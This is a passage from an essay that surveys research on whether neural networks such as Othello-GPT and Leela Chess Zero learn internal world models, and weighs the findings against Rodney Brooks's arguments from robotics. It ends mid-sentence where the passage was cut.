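The random-label test is a demanding test for a board representation. Suppose a network encoded every disc perfectly and fine-tuning only learned a weighted sum over the squares. After ten moves there are 14 discs on the board, so two boards that differ in one disc would get similar sums and usually the same answer. The network would score perfectly on respecting state but poorly on distinguishing it, because the test's ideal learner treats all boards as unrelated. A better comparison would be an ordinary network trained on the same labels with the true board as input.

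This objection does not explain the transformer's score of 0.703 for respecting state, because a network whose answers depended only on the board would score 1. The transformer's answers must also depend on the order of the moves. For example, the latest move is directly available at the point in the sequence where the network answers, and move lists that reach the same board often end in different moves. Fine-tuning on only 100 examples does little to train the network to ignore that information. The test measures which information a network most readily uses when it learns a new task, which may differ from what its activations contain.

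The low scores are therefore compatible with linear probes that read about 99% of squares correctly. A probe learns from thousands of positions labelled with the property it has to find. High accuracy per square can also leave errors on many boards. If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right on about 77% of boards, and the 98.6% that Garg measured would do so on about 41%. Many reconstructed boards could therefore contain an error without contradicting the probe results.

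Vafa and colleagues argue that when several descriptions can be read from a network's activations, ordinary probes cannot determine which one the network uses. Researchers can find out which one it uses to predict moves by editing the board encoded in the activations, but this does not show that the network will use the same description for a new task. Vafa and colleagues also cite the "bag of heuristics" account of Othello-GPT as support, although a network that computes the board with local rules could still reuse that board for other tasks.

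In another part of their study, they trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing part of the failure to the input format. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and the network never learned precisely how these tokens were arranged in space.

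Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead, with some noise added to the past positions. When a network could attend to 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When the network could attend to only two positions, probes recovered the forces better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces. A network that fails a test for one world model may therefore have learned another that predicts equally well or better.

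This remedy does not work for Othello, because the last two moves do not determine the board. Neither reply repeats the random-label test on Othello, so it is still unclear how much the Othello scores depend on the choice of openings, labels and fine-tuning method.

### One network, several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues kept the task of predicting moves but changed the rules. They used ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants.

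| Game | Legal move | Effect of trapping discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | must trap a disc | all trapped discs turn over |
| NoMidFlip | must trap a disc | only the two outermost trapped discs in a line turn over |
| DelFlank | must be next to one of the player's own discs | trapped discs leave the board |
| Iago | as in Classic | as in Classic |

DelFlank also starts with the discs spread out. Iago has the same rules as Classic but scrambled tokens, so the token for C5 in one game stands for a different square in the other. NoMidFlip differs from Classic only when a move traps at least three discs in a line, as when Black plays on the left here:

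```
before        . W W W B
Classic       B B B B B
NoMidFlip     B B W B B
```

The researchers trained networks on 20 million games of one kind, or on 40 million games divided equally between two kinds. The transcripts are not labeled with the rules that apply. Many are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards, and the best forecast of the next move is then an average of the forecasts for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose the moves so far make Classic 60% likely and NoMidFlip 40% likely, with four legal moves under Classic and five under NoMidFlip. A move that is legal in both games should get a probability of 0.6/4 + 0.4/5 = 0.23, and one that is legal only in Classic should get 0.15.

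Chawla and colleagues scored the forecasts with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the best possible forecast, Q is the network's forecast and U gives every move the same probability. D measures how far the second forecast is from the first, so α is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for uniform guessing. All networks scored at least 0.983, and training on two games lowered the scores by only about half a percentage point.

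The researchers then fitted separate linear probes for each game in the mixed networks and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity. They also calculated the similarity after rotating one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible, which gives about 0.68 even for random directions.

| Probe directions compared | As found | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
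| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

The network uses nearly the same directions for Classic and NoMidFlip. Editing a board by adding the direction from the other game's probe at every layer changed the predicted moves almost as accurately as adding the matching game's direction, even for Classic and DelFlank, whose directions are less alike.

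The DelFlank result also suggests that the shared directions encode what is on each square, and that the network then applies each game's rules to it. A move in DelFlank needs a neighbouring disc, whereas a move in Classic needs a trapped one, so the same disc has different consequences in the two games. If the directions encoded only which moves are legal, a direction from one game should not work in the other.

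The network represents the Classic and Iago boards in almost unrelated directions, but the directions for each game have the same arrangement relative to one another. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to the activations from all layers. When they fed the network a Classic game and applied this rotation after any of the first seven layers, the later layers predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α was −2.9, far worse than guessing. The rotation worked less well after the last layer, where no computation remains to use it.

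### Where the network chooses between rules

A network with one shared board still needs to decide which rules apply. In the network for Classic and NoMidFlip, this happens mostly in the middle. Probes for the identity of the game did no better in the first four layers than a probe that received only the moves, but reached about 90% fidelity from layer 5 onwards. (Chawla and colleagues number the layers from 1.)

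They switched off components one at a time and measured how much the network's preference for the correct game dropped. The largest drop came from the feed-forward part of layer 4 (3.97), followed by attention in layer 5 (1.58) and the feed-forward part of layer 5 (1.16). Switching off one attention head in layer 5 alone caused a drop of 1.77, while the next most important head in that layer caused a drop of 0.17. The feed-forward part of layer 4 produces a strong signal for squares where the two games imply different discs, and almost none for other squares.

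The team then pushed these components towards one game or the other, on transcripts legal in both. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, they measured the share that went to moves legal in Classic. This share was 48% without an edit, 68% after a push towards Classic and 1% after a push towards NoMidFlip. The same kind of push on the second most important head in layer 5 had no effect. This is good evidence that the network settles the conflict in these components, though the edit worked much better towards NoMidFlip than towards Classic.

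Switching the circuit off had little effect on most predictions. The total probability of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, so a test of average legality would barely detect the loss of the circuit. But the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

Classic and DelFlank conflict much earlier in the game. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic after ten moves. On long transcripts that are legal in both, the network mostly drops the DelFlank board. At layer 5, the Classic probes read about 99% of squares correctly and the DelFlank probes about 67%. Steering the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probes' accuracy to 77%, while steering at layer 5 hardly changed the network's predicted moves. The network seems to select one game early and then compute only that board.

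These networks learned both games from tens of millions of examples, so the study shows that a network can share a board representation between games but doesn't show that it can adapt quickly. Training a network only on Classic and then fine-tuning it on a small number of NoMidFlip games would test whether it can reuse its board representation for new rules. Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once and tested only equal mixtures of two games.

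### Sudoku without a grid of cells

All these studies describe the state as a list of squares and their contents, but results from a transformer trained on Sudoku suggest that this is not always the right description. In Sudoku, a player fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, each column and each of nine 3×3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as the steps a program took to solve it. Each token gives a cell and a digit, such as R3C5=9 for a 9 in row 3, column 5. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

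Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted three kinds of linear probe to the activations right after the starting digits:

| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit could still go in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already in a row, column or box | 243 | 100% |

The second kind of information follows from the third. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If the network stores the row, column and box separately, the direction for "5 could go here" should be the sum of three directions. If these three are perpendicular and equally long, the summed directions for two cells that share only a row should have a cosine similarity of 1/3, because they have one of three parts in common. For two cells that share a row and a box, the similarity should be 2/3.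 The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share nothing.

The network also uses this information. In 300 positions, the researchers edited the activations to indicate that the digit about to go into a cell was already in its row, column and box. Editing the middle layers changed the network's top prediction in over 99% of cases. At layers 3 and 4, the new prediction was a valid placement on the real grid in 73% to 76% of cases, so the edit usually did more than damage the network. Some attention heads focus on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already there. In the last layer, 91 neurons detect cells with only one possible digit left, and together they cover all 81 cells.

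The format makes sense because the exact position of a digit can be irrelevant to the rest of the puzzle. These two arrangements put the same digits in the same rows, columns and boxes:

```
            column 1   column 4        column 1   column 4
row 1          1          2               2          1
row 2          2          1               1          2
```

Two Sudoku grids allow exactly the same later placements if they have the same empty cells and the same digits in each row, column and box. Leaving aside backtracking, a solver needs to know nothing else, so grouping grids by these features loses nothing that matters for later moves. Grouping Othello boards by their legal next moves does lose relevant information, because boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

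The Sudoku experiment differs from the Othello experiments in other ways. Each token directly gives a cell's contents, so the network can look up a digit with attention and does not have to store the whole grid at the position that the researchers probed. The network was also trained on a solver's reasoning instead of random legal moves. The study covers one network size and one kind of puzzle.

A researcher who probed only for individual cells would have recovered the grid with 80% accuracy and might have concluded that the network had a poor world model, even though it solves nearly every puzzle. Work on Othello had already shown that probes can miss a board when they use the wrong labels, in that case black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". The Sudoku result goes further because the unit of description changes from single cells to groups of nine. Low accuracy for individual squares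 is therefore weak evidence against a world model unless researchers have also tested descriptions based on the rules.

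## Robots that act without a central model

Brooks built mobile robots that can sense their surroundings at any moment, and he argued that they need few of the internal models that other researchers gave their robots. The game networks, by contrast, have only a list of moves to work from. Whether they count against Brooks's view depends on how much internal representation he ruled out. His robots and his more careful statements don't suggest that he ruled out all of it, though his slogans do.

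### The design Brooks rejected

The standard example of the older approach was Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970. According to Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), a computer analysed images from the robot's camera and added what it found to a model of the room, written as statements in formal logic. A planning program used this model to work out a sequence of actions, which the robot carried out. This cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting became the framework for later robots.

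Shakey needed very simple rooms, with evenly lit walls, dark baseboards that marked the edge of the floor, and almost nothing inside except large painted blocks and wedges. In some experiments a person secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, according to Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). Early robots of this kind spent much of their computing time on perception and on building the model. In later ones, a single pass through the cycle often took one to five minutes, or longer. If someone walked through the room in that time, the robot would act on an outdated model.

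### A conclusion and a hypothesis

Brooks wrote "Intelligence without Representation" in 1986 and 1987 and published it in 1991. He concluded from building simple robots that, at their level of intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way, and a robot does better to use the world itself as its model. He also offered a hypothesis about intelligence in general, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for "the bulkiest parts" of an intelligent system (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*).

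The hypothesis concerns how to divide an intelligent system into parts. A traditional designer builds separate parts for perception, modelling and planning, which communicate through a shared description of the world. Brooks instead built one part for each activity, such as avoiding obstacles or following walls, and gave each its own connection from sensors to motors. His robots are direct evidence for the conclusion about simple systems, but they support the general hypothesis only if the same method also works for harder tasks. The hypothesis also covers only the "bulkiest" parts of an intelligent system, so the other parts may still use representation.

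Brooks also objected to the descriptions that researchers gave planning programs. If a researcher tells a program that a person can sit or stand on a chair, the researcher has already decided which facts about chairs matter, and the program only has to search for a solution. No single description suits every task, either. In a classic planning problem, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program receives a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* points out that this list would be useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

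The same paper explains the slogan that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, whereas an internal copy can become wrong as soon as something moves and contains only what its designer thought to include. Brooks adds that the agent must sense the world "appropriately and often enough". The argument therefore applies only to things that an agent can sense in time to act on them. For example, a robot in a corridor cannot rely on the world as its model of a can behind a closed door, because it cannot sense the can.

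Brooks also argued from evolution that moving about and sensing a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once that is in place. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. This is weak evidence, because how long an ability took to evolve also depends on whether it helped earlier animals survive. Brooks considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and that progress became fast once they existed, but he rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

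### How Herbert picked up a can

Brooks's subsumption architecture consists of layers of simple machines, each with a few internal states, timers and stored numbers. Each layer produces a complete behaviour, and engineers add new layers without changing the old ones. A new layer can block a message in an older layer or replace it with its own. In most of the robots, each intervention lasted about 0.08 seconds, so a layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

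Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The robot moved in the direction of the combined force. The second layer made the robot wander by adding a new random direction about every ten seconds. The third steered towards distant places and relied on the lowest layer to avoid people.

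Herbert, a later robot, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours sent each other no messages. Each one responded to its own sensors, and a fixed order of priority determined which controlled the motors.

| What the sensors detect | What Herbert does |
|---|---|
| The laser scanner finds a shape like a can | Drives until its arm is lined up with the can |
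| The wheels have stopped turning | Starts to move its arm |
| Sensors on the arm find the can | Places one finger on each side of it |
| Something breaks the infrared beam between the fingers | Closes its hand |
| The hand has grasped something | Pulls back its arm |

The can-finding part stops the robot in the right place. The arm then responds to the stopped wheels, without receiving any signal that a can is there. One behaviour sets off the next by changing the world.

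This makes the robot flexible in ways that nobody had to program. If a person puts a can between Herbert's fingers, the can breaks the beam, the hand closes and the arm pulls back, even though the robot has not searched for anything. A controller that followed a plan might have no step for a can that arrives early, but Herbert does not predict what comes next, so the early arrival does not disrupt it.

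Herbert's designers had decided that it should store nothing for longer than three seconds, so it also used its hand in place of a memory. It navigated with rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left", with one set for the way out and another for the way back. The distance between its fingers determined which set applied, since a robot holding a can should be on its way home.

Brooks reported that Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times, found them in some tens of trials and navigated for many hours. It performed the whole task, from setting out to returning with a can, in one final demonstration. Loose chips limited it to about 15 minutes between failures. These results show the method can work in an ordinary office, but nobody ran a robot with a central model on the same task. Brooks acknowledged that such performance is hard to evaluate and that critics doubted the approach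 would scale.

He also concluded that observers easily credit a system with more internal structure than it has. Herbert seemed to plan paths and build maps but did neither. Competent behaviour alone, including playing legal moves in Othello or chess, is therefore poor evidence of an internal model.

### Toto's map

Herbert could retrace its path only because its designers had chosen the rules carefully. A robot that has to travel to any place on request needs some record of where places are. Maja Mataric, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, built such a robot, Toto. It had 12 sonar sensors and a compass, and its lower layers made it wander and follow walls.

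Another layer recognised landmarks such as walls, corridors and areas of clutter. Toto also contained many identical small networks that were initially unused. When the robot came across a new landmark, one of these networks came to represent it and formed links to the networks for neighbouring places. The linked networks formed a map, and the most active network at any moment indicated where the robot was.

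Suppose Toto is at landmark A and someone presses the button for landmark D. The network for D sends a signal to its neighbours, which pass it on and keep track of the distance. If one route from D to A runs through B and C and a shorter one runs through E, the signal that reaches A through E records the shorter distance, so Toto drives towards E. The network for E then gives the next direction. No part of the robot holds the whole route, and no separate planning program reads the map.

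The researchers improved this system by adding a part that predicted which landmark should come next, so that Toto could detect when it was lost and find its place again. Another part estimated the robot's rough position from compass readings over time, which helped it tell similar landmarks apart.

Toto therefore had a lasting internal model of places it could not currently sense, and used it to choose where to go. Brooks presented this as a success for his approach and concluded that such systems can have expectations, plans and goals without representations that are central, symbolic or available for a general program to manipulate.

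### Little central representation, or none?

Critics often took Brooks to mean that a robot should contain no representation of the world. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he called this criticism "invalid" and wrote that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world". He pointed out that the earlier paper had already described layers that extract only the aspects of the world relevant to them.

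| Kind of internal state | Brooks's position |
|---|---|
| Timers, stored numbers and other short-term state | Uses them in nearly all his robots |
| Partial models that serve a particular task | Accepts them |
| A map spread over many active parts | Accepts it where the task requires one |
| A complete central model of the surroundings | Rejects it as impossible to obtain and unnecessary |
| Symbols that a general reasoning program combines | Rejects them |

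Brooks claims that intelligent behaviour needs little central representation, not that it needs no representation at all, although his titles encouraged people to read him that way. He summarised "Intelligence without Representation" as saying that intelligent behaviour does not require "explicit manipulable internal representations", which is a much narrower claim than the title suggests.

Brooks expected his approach to account eventually for all of human intelligence, and called this an empirical question. Other researchers were combining layers like his with a traditional planner that made the long-term decisions. He thought this only postponed the planner's problems, and he denied that he secretly considered such a hybrid necessary.

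The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. It allows distributed and partial models, so finding a model inside a system does not refute Brooks. A critic would have to show that the system needs a central model, or one that several different processes can read and manipulate.

### Kirsh on things that are not there to be sensed

The best-known objection of the time, Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper. Kirsh thought the real disagreement was about concepts rather than representation. Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with things in the world, such as the edge of an object, and if that is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representation too. An agent that has the concept "red" can recognise what red things have in common and consider whether some other object might be red.

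Kirsh granted that perception can guide much behaviour without concepts, and gave jigsaw puzzles as an example. A player can see whether a piece fits, and a piece in the right place never spoils a later move, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. This works only if the agent can perceive enough cues from where it is and its actions have no bad consequences that it cannot undo.

Many ordinary activities do not meet these conditions. Kirsh listed five kinds:

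- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
- using information that does not depend on one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as making room for a new pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, such as much of language and music

Someone making tea for guests, for example, has to know how many people are coming in order to get out enough cups. Simple control systems may be able to pour and stir, but the number of guests is not visible in the kitchen. Similarly, someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see the friend on crutches and look for that, even though nothing in view has changed.

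Kirsh wrote the article in 1987, before Mataric's results, and doubted that a robot could find its way back without a record independent of its viewpoint. Toto answers this part of his objection, because it used a distributed map to travel to landmarks out of sight. But it could not follow advice, predict another agent's behaviour or compare the results of possible actions. The philosopher Andy Clark later called tasks that involve absent or abstract things "representation-hungry".

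Comparing possible actions is the hardest of these cases for Brooks. Better sensors can provide more information about the world as it is, but they can't detect what would happen if the agent acted differently. The agent can try an action and observe the result, but only when mistakes are tolerable. Otherwise it needs some internal way to work out the consequences, whether or not that involves a central model.

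Brooks argued that concepts are impractical because retrieving and reasoning with organised memories takes too long in a changing world. Kirsh replied that people choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second when they speak. This shows that brains can use concepts quickly, but not that the computers of the time could. Kirsh also questioned whether 97% of human activity needs no concepts, the figure the article uses for Brooks's position. The percentage depends on how one counts activities, and language and teaching have given people a huge number of new ones.

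### Etzioni on agents without bodies

Etzioni (1993) raised a second objection in *Intelligence without Robots*. He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but claimed that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment. Experiments there cost less, and researchers can study planning without first solving problems of vision and movement.

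Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built "softbots", or software robots. A softbot acts by issuing commands that change files, and senses by issuing commands that return information, such as a list of the files in a directory. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes one that could also send mail, transfer files and query several internet search services. Its environment was too large and changed too often for anyone to give the softbot a complete and correct model of it.

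Brooks distinguished between being situated, which means responding to current surroundings, and being embodied, which means having a body through which to experience the world. Brooks gave an airline reservation system as an example of a situated system without a body, since its answers change with its database but it only exchanges messages. An industrial robot that spray-paints objects by repeating fixed movements has a body but is not situated. Brooks wanted systems to have both properties, and dismissed typed input and output because they have no grounding in the physical world.

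The case against central models, however, depends mainly on the agent being situated. A softbot that needs to know which files exist can list them again, and the new list will be more reliable than a stored copy. Etzioni's objection therefore weakens the claim that agents need bodies, but it leaves the argument against central models largely intact and even extends it to software. The softbot work also showed the limits of that argument, because it led the group back to planning, this time with incomplete information and with actions taken between planning steps.

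### What the elephant has to do with chess

The title of Brooks's 1990 paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", refers to a point about fair tests and is not a claim that chess requires no internal model. When Brooks presented his robots, people often objected that the robots could not do some other task. He replied that nobody complains when a medical expert system can't climb a mountain. Similarly, it would be unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

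Chess was a natural example because it had long been a favourite problem in artificial intelligence. Brooks recalls that Alan Turing recommended games and code-breaking for early work on machine thought because they require little contact with the outside world. Brooks thought this lack of contact made them a poor guide to the rest of intelligence. Traditional programs reasoned impressively in very simple worlds, and their designers hoped the methods would carry over to complex ones. Brooks instead built robots that did simple things in complex worlds, hoping to extend his methods to harder tasks.

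He also warned against "puzzlitis", the habit of testing a system on the most obscure case its critics can think of. Making a robot handle such cases complicates it and may make it less reliable at its ordinary work. He preferred problems that arise naturally for a machine in a physical environment.

Brooks's elephant argument excuses his robots from playing chess only for now. He acknowledged the tension between asking for limited tests and claiming to have found the foundation of all intelligence, but answered that supporters of symbolic systems also worked towards their goals in steps. To cover human intelligence, his approach would eventually have to explain how people play chess.

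## Whether the game models count against Brooks's claim

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT develop an internal board although nobody built one into them. This seems to count against Brooks, who thought that engineers gave their robots internal models that the robots did not need. The argument runs as follows:

1. The networks carry a board that researchers can read from their activations.
2. They use this board to predict moves.
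3. Nobody designed the board into them.
4. Therefore, learning favours internal models, even where a designer would avoid them.

Li and colleagues published evidence for all three premises in 2022, but they did not go on to infer the conclusion. Later probes and edits strengthened the evidence for the first two premises. Richens, Abel and colleagues come closest to drawing the conclusion in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They contrast Brooks's view with "mounting evidence" that agents trained without an explicit world model may learn an implicit one, and cite Othello-GPT as an example.

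### Does the network represent the board?

Something can carry information without representing anything. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, gives the example of the "Weather Rock", which hangs from a tree outside an Australian club. According to its sign, a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. Any other rock outdoors carries the same information. A thermometer differs from a rock because its function is to indicate the temperature.

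A board that only a probe could read would be like the rock. The 2025 paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* makes a similar point about language models. It argues that a match between a model's internal structure and the world is not enough for representation on its own, but may be enough if the match plays an appropriate role in the model.

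*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* considers a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT's board to a jet stream in a climate model. An expert could find the jet stream in the simulation even if no variable stands for it, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. The paper offers three replies:

- Linear probes can read the board, so the network has not buried it in a tangle of activations.
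- The probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and form a recognisable grid when plotted in two dimensions.
- Edits to the board change the predicted moves in the way the rules require.

The argument depends mostly on the edits, because a jet stream might also be easy to read from a climate model, for example as a weighted sum of wind speeds. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether the network uses the grid, and Li and colleagues found a weaker version of it even in probes trained on random projections of the moves.

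Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from edits can be circular, because a researcher who expects a network to respond sensibly to a changed board has already assumed that the network has a causal model. The warning has limited force here, because the experiments could have failed, as they did with Hazineh and colleagues' single-layer network.

### What learning favours

Researchers prepared the network's input, although they did not build a representation of the board into its parameters. A transcript reduces a game to a list of squares, whereas a robot watching the same game through a camera would first have to find the board and distinguish discs from hands and shadows. The game networks are therefore open to Brooks's complaint that researchers do the abstraction for their programs. They show that a network can learn a representation of the board from a clean symbolic record, but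 not that it would learn one from raw perception.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, regard Othello-GPT as tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models in toy domains. They say this extends to ordinary language models only if the training text contains enough information to build a world model and the pressure to predict well is strong enough to make the network build it. Random Othello games meet both conditions, because the moves determine the board and the network predicts best only by identifying the legal moves exactly.

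Under these conditions, learning does favour a model of the board, and Rofin and colleagues found that this model is fuller than predicting the next move requires. But a network can also predict quite well without using such a model, as the single-layer network did.

The more serious gap is in the last clause of the conclusion, "even where a designer would avoid them". A designer writing a program to list the legal moves after a given transcript would almost certainly have it replay the game on an internal board. To test the conclusion, researchers need a task in which an agent can sense what it needs, so they can see whether it learns a model anyway.

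### A board the network cannot see

Brooks thought the world could serve as its own model if the agent sensed it appropriately and often enough. Othello-GPT never senses the board, so it cannot look at D5 to see whether the disc there is black. A defender of Brooks can therefore accept all the experiments on the game networks and still deny that they bear on robots that can look around.

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described two kinds of "representation-hungry" problems, for which an agent is likely to need some internal stand-in. In the first kind, the right behaviour depends on things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible. In the second, it depends on a property whose instances share no simple physical feature.

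Othello played from a transcript has both features. The board is absent from the input, and the many move lists that leave a black disc on D5 share no simple pattern. Someone who accepts Brooks's account of how a robot avoids obstacles could still expect a network to need a representation of the board here, so finding one does not count against that account.

However, if this defence works because the board is out of sight, it implies that behaviour involving absent things tends to require internal models. Kirsh's examples suggest that much of the human behaviour Brooks hoped to explain is of this kind. Brooks could still reply that the necessary models are partial and distributed, as Toto's map was. But Mataric designed Toto to build a map, whereas Othello-GPT developed its model of the board without being designed to. Othello-GPT is therefore better evidence that the need for a model can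 come from the task and not from an engineer's habits.

### The transcript as an outside memory

The experiments also allow the opposite reading, that the network's world is the transcript and the network senses it all the time. The input at each move contains every earlier move, and attention can draw on any of them at every layer, so the network does not have to remember the game any more than a person with a scoresheet does.

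This comparison with Brooks is an inference from how transformers work. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* makes the related point that the network may have to repeat work at later positions when earlier positions finish it in too late a layer to share, but the paper does not apply this to Brooks.

Some of the experiments fit this reading. In one case, Li and colleagues edited a disc's colour in a single layer, and the next layer restored the old colour from earlier positions, much as a robot might correct a mistake by looking again. Toshniwal and colleagues' chess networks also did worse when they could not attend to the whole game.

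The network may not start from scratch each time, though. If Maar is right, attention heads copy partly computed disc colours from earlier positions in the move sequence, so the network uses its own intermediate results as well as the moves. In these transformers, the activations at one position never depend on later moves, so a computer can save them or recalculate them for each new move with identical results. Whether the network "keeps" a board or "rebuilds" it therefore depends partly on the software that runs it.

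A larger difficulty is that the transcript doesn't show the current board. Herbert's sensors respond to a can that is there now, whereas the transcript lists past moves without the flips they caused. The network can consult the transcript instead of storing the game, but it still has to compute who owns each disc. Treating the transcript as an outside memory therefore counts against the idea that the network maintains a lasting model from move to move, but doesn't weaken the evidence for a temporary one.

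Recurrent networks, which cannot look back at earlier moves, would better test whether a network keeps a lasting model. The recurrent networks that Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained rarely predicted illegal moves, so their running states must preserve much about the game. Researchers could probe and edit those states to see whether they represent the board.

### Local rules and Brooks's layers

Müller concludes that Brooks's robots have "as much or as little representation" as traditional systems and are distinguished by their lack of central control. By this standard, Othello-GPT resembles Brooks's robots more than it resembles Shakey. It seems to compute the board with many small rules that respond to particular squares, rather than with a general program for analyzing the game. Its predictions come from many neurons that each raise or lower the scores of a few squares, and no known component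 uses the whole board to choose a move.

Despite this resemblance, transformers differ from Brooks's machines in how their parts communicate. The parts of Brooks's machines sent signals along particular wires and, as Müller notes, could not share their internal states. In a transformer, every component reads from the same residual stream and adds its output to it. Li and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper on world models that several layers may read and write a single world model in that stream.

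The edits demonstrate this sharing. Changing one disc on the internal board, at several layers if necessary, can make several moves legal or illegal at once, even though different neurons detect the lines those moves depend on. Herbert has no shared representation that could be edited this way. Each of its behaviours responds to its own sensors, so an experimenter who wanted the whole robot to act as if it had found a can would have to give each behaviour false sensor readings separately.

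Othello-GPT's board is thus central only in that many processes share it; no central program reasons with it. Müller quotes Brooks's sarcastic remark that representation had become important only as "an interface between otherwise isolated modules and conference papers". Inside Othello-GPT, the board does act as an interface between the parts that compute who owns each disc and the parts that find legal moves, though no engineer divided the network into those parts. This is the game networks' clearest evidence against Brooks, because it shows that a shared description can be useful to the system itself as well as to the people who build it.

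### Agents that can look only some of the time

The Othello experiments never give the network access to the board, so they can't show whether access matters. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) varied an agent's access to its surroundings. At each time step, the agent received a real observation with a fixed probability p. Otherwise it received one generated by a second network, which took the previous observation and the agent's last action as input. The agent could not distinguish real observations from generated ones. Training adjusted both networks to earn more reward, and never rewarded the second one for predicting accurately.

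In one task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it upright and balance it by moving the cart. Agents could still do this when they saw the real cart only 10% of the time. At 5%, they succeeded about half the time.

Freeman and colleagues tested whether the second network had learned how the cart and pole move by training new agents entirely on its invented observations and then transferring them to the real task. The new agents were more likely to swing up the real pole when the network came from an agent with a low p, which could rarely look, although they usually balanced the pole only briefly. When the original agents could look often, they did not need a model of the cart's motion, and the second network never learned one.

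This is close to a direct test of Brooks's condition, and the result supports it. The agents learned a model only when they could not look often enough.

The models they learned were also incomplete in ways that suited the task. One model was inaccurate when the pole was nearly upright, so its simulated pole balanced at a tilt, but keeping a nearly upright pole balanced takes only an occasional look. In another task, agents moved around a grid to collect apples and avoid fires. A typical model reliably predicted the results of moving down and right but not of moving up and left, and the agent still did well. These models closely resemble the partial, task-specific models that Brooks accepted.

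Too little contact with the world also did harm. In a car-racing game, agents could still drive around the track when they missed 70% of the frames, but with p close to zero, the second network's output no longer matched the real road. The researchers measured what this network had learned by training a simple controller on its internal activations. On average, the controller worked best with networks trained at a p of about 40%.

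The experiment is limited as evidence about what emerges. Freeman and colleagues built a separate network to fill in missing observations, so they provided the place for a model, and training determined only what went into it. At high p, their test shows that this network did not learn useful dynamics, but the agent might still have represented something elsewhere. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions a later result that is less affected by the first problem: Wijmans and colleagues reported in 2023 that blind navigation agents had developed maps in their memories. One would expect this result at the extreme end of Freeman and colleagues' scale.

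### A network that is given the board

Seeing the current position does not tell a network what will happen next. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, makes it possible to study prediction separately from keeping track of the present. Its transformer receives the complete position, with each of the 64 squares treated as a token, so it never has to work out where the pieces are. If networks developed internal models only to replace what they cannot sense, Leela would have little need for one.

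In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues showed that the network in the chess engine Leela represents moves that nobody has played yet. They studied the network without the search program it normally runs with, using about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White wins only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move when each player's turn is counted separately.

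Three kinds of evidence indicate that the network takes the third move into account when choosing the first:

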